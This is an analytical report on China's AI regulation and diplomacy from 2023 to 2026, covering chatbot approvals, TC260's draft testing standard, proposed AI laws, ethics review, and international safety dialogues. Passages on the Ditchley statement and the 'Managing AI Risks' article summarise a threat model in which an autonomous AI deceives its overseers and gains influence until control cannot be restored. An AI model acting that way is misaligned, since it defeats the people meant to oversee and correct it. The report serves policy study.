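Article 17 requires filing rather than a licence, and only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the big chatbots had to wait for government approval. An entry in the algorithm registry was evidently not enough, since Baidu's Ernie Bot was on a list of 41 deep synthesis algorithms that the CAC published on 20 June 2023, but Baidu could not open it to everyone until the end of August.

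The first approvals came late on 30 August, and the companies began opening their services that night and the next day. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* lists five developers from Beijing (Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin Group, Zhipu AI, Baichuan AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation) and three from Shanghai (SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai AI Laboratory).

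Other reports give a total of eleven because they add three companies based elsewhere. Dong (2023) cited a Beijing News report that Huawei and Tencent, both from Shenzhen, and iFlytek, from Hefei, were also preparing to launch. Alibaba was on neither list, although a source at the company said it had completed its filing too.

Ernie Bot topped Apple's chart of free apps in China within twelve hours. DW's *Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* (2023) noted that the new chatbots would face extreme censorship on certain topics.

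### How TC260 proposed to test a chatbot

The Interim Measures required a security assessment but gave no pass mark. TC260 proposed one on 11 October in a draft standard, translated as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). TC260's own English title had "security" where the translators chose "safety". The draft lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate socialist core values, such as incitement to subversion, terrorism and pornography
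- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breaches of privacy
- two failures in sensitive services such as medical advice, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones

Before launching a chatbot, a company checks each source of training data, such as a web forum. If more than 5% of the material from the forum is "illegal and unhealthy information", a category from earlier internet rules, the company must blacklist the forum. It must also filter such material out of the sources it keeps.

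The company then draws at least 4,000 random items from all its training data, and people check them against the 31 risks. At least 96% must pass, so a sample of 4,000 may contain no more than 160 failures. If 5% of the data were bad, the sample would contain about 200 failures on average, and the company would almost certainly fail. A second check uses keywords and automated classifiers on at least a tenth of the data, and 98% must pass.

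The company then tests the finished model by writing at least 2,000 questions that cover every risk on the list and putting at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each of three checks, which use human reviewers, keywords and a classifier.

A company must also show that its chatbot refuses at least 285 of 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 questions it should answer. The questions it should answer have to include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

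The draft allowed a company to do all this testing itself or hire someone else. If it did its own testing, at least three senior people had to sign the report. Either way, the company had to submit the results with its filing. The draft also barred companies from building on any foundation model that its developer had not filed, which would have ruled out unregistered foreign models for public services in China.

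None of the 31 risks is about what a very capable model might do or help someone to do. The draft has no test for whether a chatbot can help build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and none for deception or resistance to human control. A company could include a few such questions under terrorism or national security, but the draft doesn't require it to. The scoring would also work badly for these dangers, because instructions for a weapon would count as one failure in a thousand, the same as an offensive stereotype. The limit of 100 failures may be tolerable for rude answers but would be far too high for weapons instructions.

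TC260 issued the final requirements, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, on 29 February 2024. A full national standard has been in force since November 2025. The translators' introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the national standard is much more detailed than an earlier draft on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. It expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

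In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum issued a decision calling for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan told the China Media Project that this was the first time such a high-level document had directly treated AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content.

### The scholars' draft AI law

On 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect, legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft of a much broader AI law. According to Concordia AI, they proposed a National AI Office and a "negative list" of high-risk products and services. Researching, developing or providing anything on the list would require a government permit. Applicants would need staff who understood human supervision and technical measures to keep the AI safe and controllable. Providers would also have to ensure that a person could step in or take over at any point while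 the system was running.

The scholars wanted extra duties for developers of foundation models, the general models that others build products on. An independent body, made up mostly of outsiders, would report on each developer every year. Companies would have to report safety incidents to the government, and regulators could order audits.

Permits for research would have covered models that never reach the public, which the Interim Measures did not. How much the permits would have reduced extreme risk depends on what the government put on the list. The yearly reports were about "social responsibility", which is very different from testing for dangerous capabilities.

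The draft had no official standing. The State Council, China's cabinet, had put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but a government body would write that law. Concordia AI noted that the academy, though prominent and state-supervised, had not generally been a key influence on AI policy. Sun and Zeng nevertheless called the draft a likely precursor to a comprehensive law.

No such law had passed by November 2026. The State Council again promised to speed up comprehensive legislation in its 2026 plan, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May. The national legislature's own plan was more cautious. It asked the relevant bodies to research and draft an AI law but left open when lawmakers would consider it. An NDRC spokesman promised faster progress on 31 July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, and another NDRC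 official did so on 3 November. On 4 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed that China still had no unified AI law. Lawmakers ended their session on 6 November by adopting laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The delay is partly deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same institute that produced the 2023 draft, told Legal Daily that China should regulate particular fields first and pass a single law when conditions were ripe. He argued that a broad law written too early could end up as a set of vague principles. He did want lawmakers to put algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-level law, which has more authority than ministry rules.

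Local governments also tried out their own rules. Shanghai and Guangdong issued AI policies in November 2023. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, described local AI laws as a way to explore what national safety regulation might look like. Zhang was more sceptical of the early local laws, which she thought did more to promote the industry than to protect the public.

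### Ethics review

The ethics review measures came closer than any other binding rule of 2023 to regulating AI research itself. MOST and nine other departments issued them in October, and they took effect on 1 December. An institution that does AI research in an ethically sensitive field must set up a review committee with at least seven members. Researchers must tell the committee why the work is necessary, what ethical risks it carries and how they will reduce those risks.

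For three kinds of AI, the committee's approval is not enough, and local or ministerial authorities must arrange a review by independent experts before development begins. Concordia AI describes them as follows:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health

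The third category could matter for extreme risk. The Interim Measures would not cover a laboratory that built a highly autonomous agent only for its own use, but the laboratory might still need an outside review under the ethics rules. Concordia AI thought the category could cover a broad range of systems and that the ethics rules were detailed enough to help enforcement, though their importance would depend on how strictly officials applied them. It would also depend on how officials treated general-purpose models, because the list describes applications, and a developer of a large language model could argue that it had no particular application in mind when it started training.

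## China in international AI diplomacy, July to November 2023

On 18 July 2023, five days after the CAC published the Interim Measures, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke for the government. Zeng Yi, who had signed the extinction statement in May, spoke as an expert.

### The Security Council and the BRICS study group

Zhang Jun wanted countries to set up systems for warning about AI risks and responding to them, and to test AI more thoroughly. He said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments." He also warned that terrorists could misuse AI. Concordia AI took the remarks on human control to mean that the Chinese government was aware of extreme risks and concerned about them.

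In the same speech, Zhang Jun attacked the United States, accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang explains this as a reference to American controls on semiconductor exports. Huang also notes that Zhang Jun wanted each country to regulate AI according to its own circumstances. That weakens the demand for a stop button, because each country would decide for itself whether its systems could be stopped.

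Zeng gave a much stronger warning, saying that AI carried a risk of human extinction and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, a problem that might take decades to solve. He was talking about future systems, since he doubted that generative AI was really intelligent. He proposed a Security Council working group on AI and asked that humans keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. In 2024, China and the United States agreed on something very close to his proposal on nuclear weapons.

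In August, Xi Jinping proposed an AI study group for BRICS, whose members were then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Huang describes it as an alternative to Western efforts, many of which centred on rich countries that produce AI.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced a fuller position on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), makes eleven suggestions. These are the positions that matter most for diplomacy and extreme risk:

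- **Sovereignty:** Companies that supply AI abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs.
- **Equal rights:** Every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have the same right to develop and use AI.
- **Exclusive groups:** China opposes groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.
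- **Testing:** Countries should build a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, with different rules for different levels.
- **Human control:** Developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control and that others can review, monitor and trace it.
- **The UN:** China supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative is not binding on anyone, including China. Five days after Xi's speech, Zhang Jun's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) asked the UN to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. This distributed it to every member state without a vote.

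The Initiative can be read as a commitment to safety. Huang points out that its ideas on testing and risk levels resemble American, British and EU proposals, and thinks this could make it easier for democracies to work with China on shared dangers. Concordia AI saw the passage on terrorists as a sign that China might want to share information about misuse. Some of the text, such as the passage on ethics review, also matched what China was doing at home.

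Huang also noticed that the official English version used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", and thought this could signal a shift towards more practical concerns. The wording is weak evidence, since both words translate 安全. Two weeks later, China's representative at Bletchley Park offered more dialogue on "AI safety".

The other reading is that China wanted allies against American export controls. The choice of venue and the promise of a greater voice for developing countries support this, as does a briefing that Chinese officials gave to foreign and domestic journalists on 24 November. According to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, a CAC official, Gao Lin, asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together. Taken literally, the question makes cooperation on risk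 depend on access to technology.

The two readings are compatible, but the text is more precise about influence than about safety. The passages on supply chains and exclusive groups object to policies the United States had in place. The passage on human control sets no threshold or deadline, does not say who would check compliance, and places the duty on developers, not governments. The Initiative also encourages countries to release AI under open-source terms but does not discuss how to control a dangerous model once copies are public.

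China has since continued to pursue international institutions for AI, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a Chinese vice foreign minister told UN members that September that the new body could complement the UN's work on AI. At the Security Council the day before, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

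China launched the organisation in Shanghai in 2026. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes that some people in American policy circles saw it as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains. At the Shanghai AI conference that July, China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

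### The scientists at Ditchley Park

In the same month as Xi's announcement, scientists from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and other European countries met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The conveners were Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao and Russell had debated the control of AI at the Beijing forum in June.

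Their joint statement covered misuse, such as help for terrorists who want weapons of mass destruction, and the possibility that future systems "may escape human control altogether." Together, the scientists believed, these dangers meant that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They made these proposals:

1. Governments should require developers to register every model above a certain level of capability.
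2. Outside auditors should check how safe those models are and how well developers protect them from theft and tampering, and developers should share their own risk assessments.
3. Governments should agree on red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down.
4. Leading developers and governments should spend at least a third of their AI research funds on safety and governance.

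China already required companies to register and undergo security reviews when a service could influence the public. Under the Ditchley proposal, registration would depend on a model's capabilities, so a laboratory would have to register a very capable model even if it never released it.

Also in October, 24 researchers published the article "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". Four of them were Chinese: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law. The article too proposed that a third of research budgets go to safety and ethics, and that governments register frontier models and test them for dangerous capabilities. It gave more space to how people might lose control of AI. An autonomous system could adopt a harmful goal, deceive its overseers and gain influence in society until nobody could reverse the process. The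 article also covered existing harms such as discrimination.

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Bengio worked on both texts, so the agreement between the texts is not independent confirmation. Neither text bound any government, because the scientists had no authority to commit one. Xue and Gao came closest to official influence, as members of the MOST committee that advises on AI governance, but their signatures did not commit the ministry. The Ditchley group also left the hardest work to governments, which was to define the red lines and find a way to enforce them.

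The dialogue continued, and by June 2025 its participants had issued three statements, two of which Xue signed, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Yao's public warnings also became starker than in 2023. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he compared AI to a new and far more powerful species and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

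### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The invitation was controversial in Britain, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw it. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out the world's leading AI powers.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister at MOST who had spoken at the Beijing conference in June. At the opening plenary, Wu presented the main points of the new Initiative, including human control and a stronger voice for developing countries. He also offered to help build an international mechanism for governing AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI attended as well.

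China, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to continue a global dialogue on AI. They did not agree to test any model, share any data or pass any law. The wording still matters for China's record because the signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", while China's own Initiative, two weeks earlier, had mentioned only "unpredictable risks".

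Sunak called the Chinese signature "a good start" but kept the more practical work to a smaller group. On the second day, the United States, Britain, several of their partners and leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release. China was not part of that agreement, nor of the guidelines for building AI systems securely that British and American cybersecurity agencies issued later that month. Geopolitechs noted that 21 other agencies had helped with the guidelines and that every G7 country took part.

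Chinese experts joined the scientific work that came out of the summit. Britain asked Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety. Zeng Yi was on its advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body to study and test advanced models. China had no equivalent for more than a year. Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese institute to a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a place in the new international discussions. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the BAAI conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own institutions, and some websites appeared in the name of a Chinese institute before one existed.

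The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the association as China's version of an AI safety institute and said it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government was behind it.

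The association they describe had little in common with its British counterpart. The British institute received about £50 million a year from the government and had more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 the Chinese association seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and it did not test models, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name puts "development" first.

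These details suggest that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. That can still be useful, since foreign institutes now know whom to contact. The association's founding document also went further than the 2023 Initiative. The association's members called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao and Xue, who helped build the association, had made similar arguments in 2023.

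The association was launched at a poor time for working with the United States. The Trump administration had turned away from safety, and in June 2025 it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. BAAI, one of the association's main members, was also on a US trade blacklist, which made contact with it harder.

### Talks between China and the United States

Xi and Joe Biden met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, including through a dialogue between the governments. The US described the agreement more narrowly, saying the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. Concordia AI observed that AI came first among the areas of cooperation in the Chinese account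 and third in the American one, which might reflect how much each side cared about it.

The order is probably weak evidence of who wanted the talks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden official recalled that Washington had pushed hard for the subject and that China at first gave it "a cold shoulder", partly out of anger over export controls. In this account, Beijing changed its mind when it saw that the world expected leadership from both countries and that it had little to lose by talking. The difference in substance lasted longer. At the November briefing, an official from China's industry ministry hoped for deeper cooperation in AI technology, but the American account had included no offer of such cooperation.

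The Chinese and US governments held one round of talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (China Daily, 2024) reported that both governments called the talks "constructive", but Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very limited consensus and no agreement. Later that year, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Concordia AI credits to the dialogue in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

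President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese experts raised more issues. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents, since one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone.

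American sceptics doubted that China would bargain honestly. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argued for a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he considered the only way to change Beijing's calculations. The events of 2023 only partly support this view. The controls helped make China reluctant to talk, but China came to Geneva while they were still in force. It conceded little there, so the controls had not made it much more flexible.

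At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The official accounts again differed, this time on the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to it. The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

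Bessent set out more practical plans on 10 November. The two countries would share methods for testing models, along with the channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

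Bessent nevertheless said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China understands the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.
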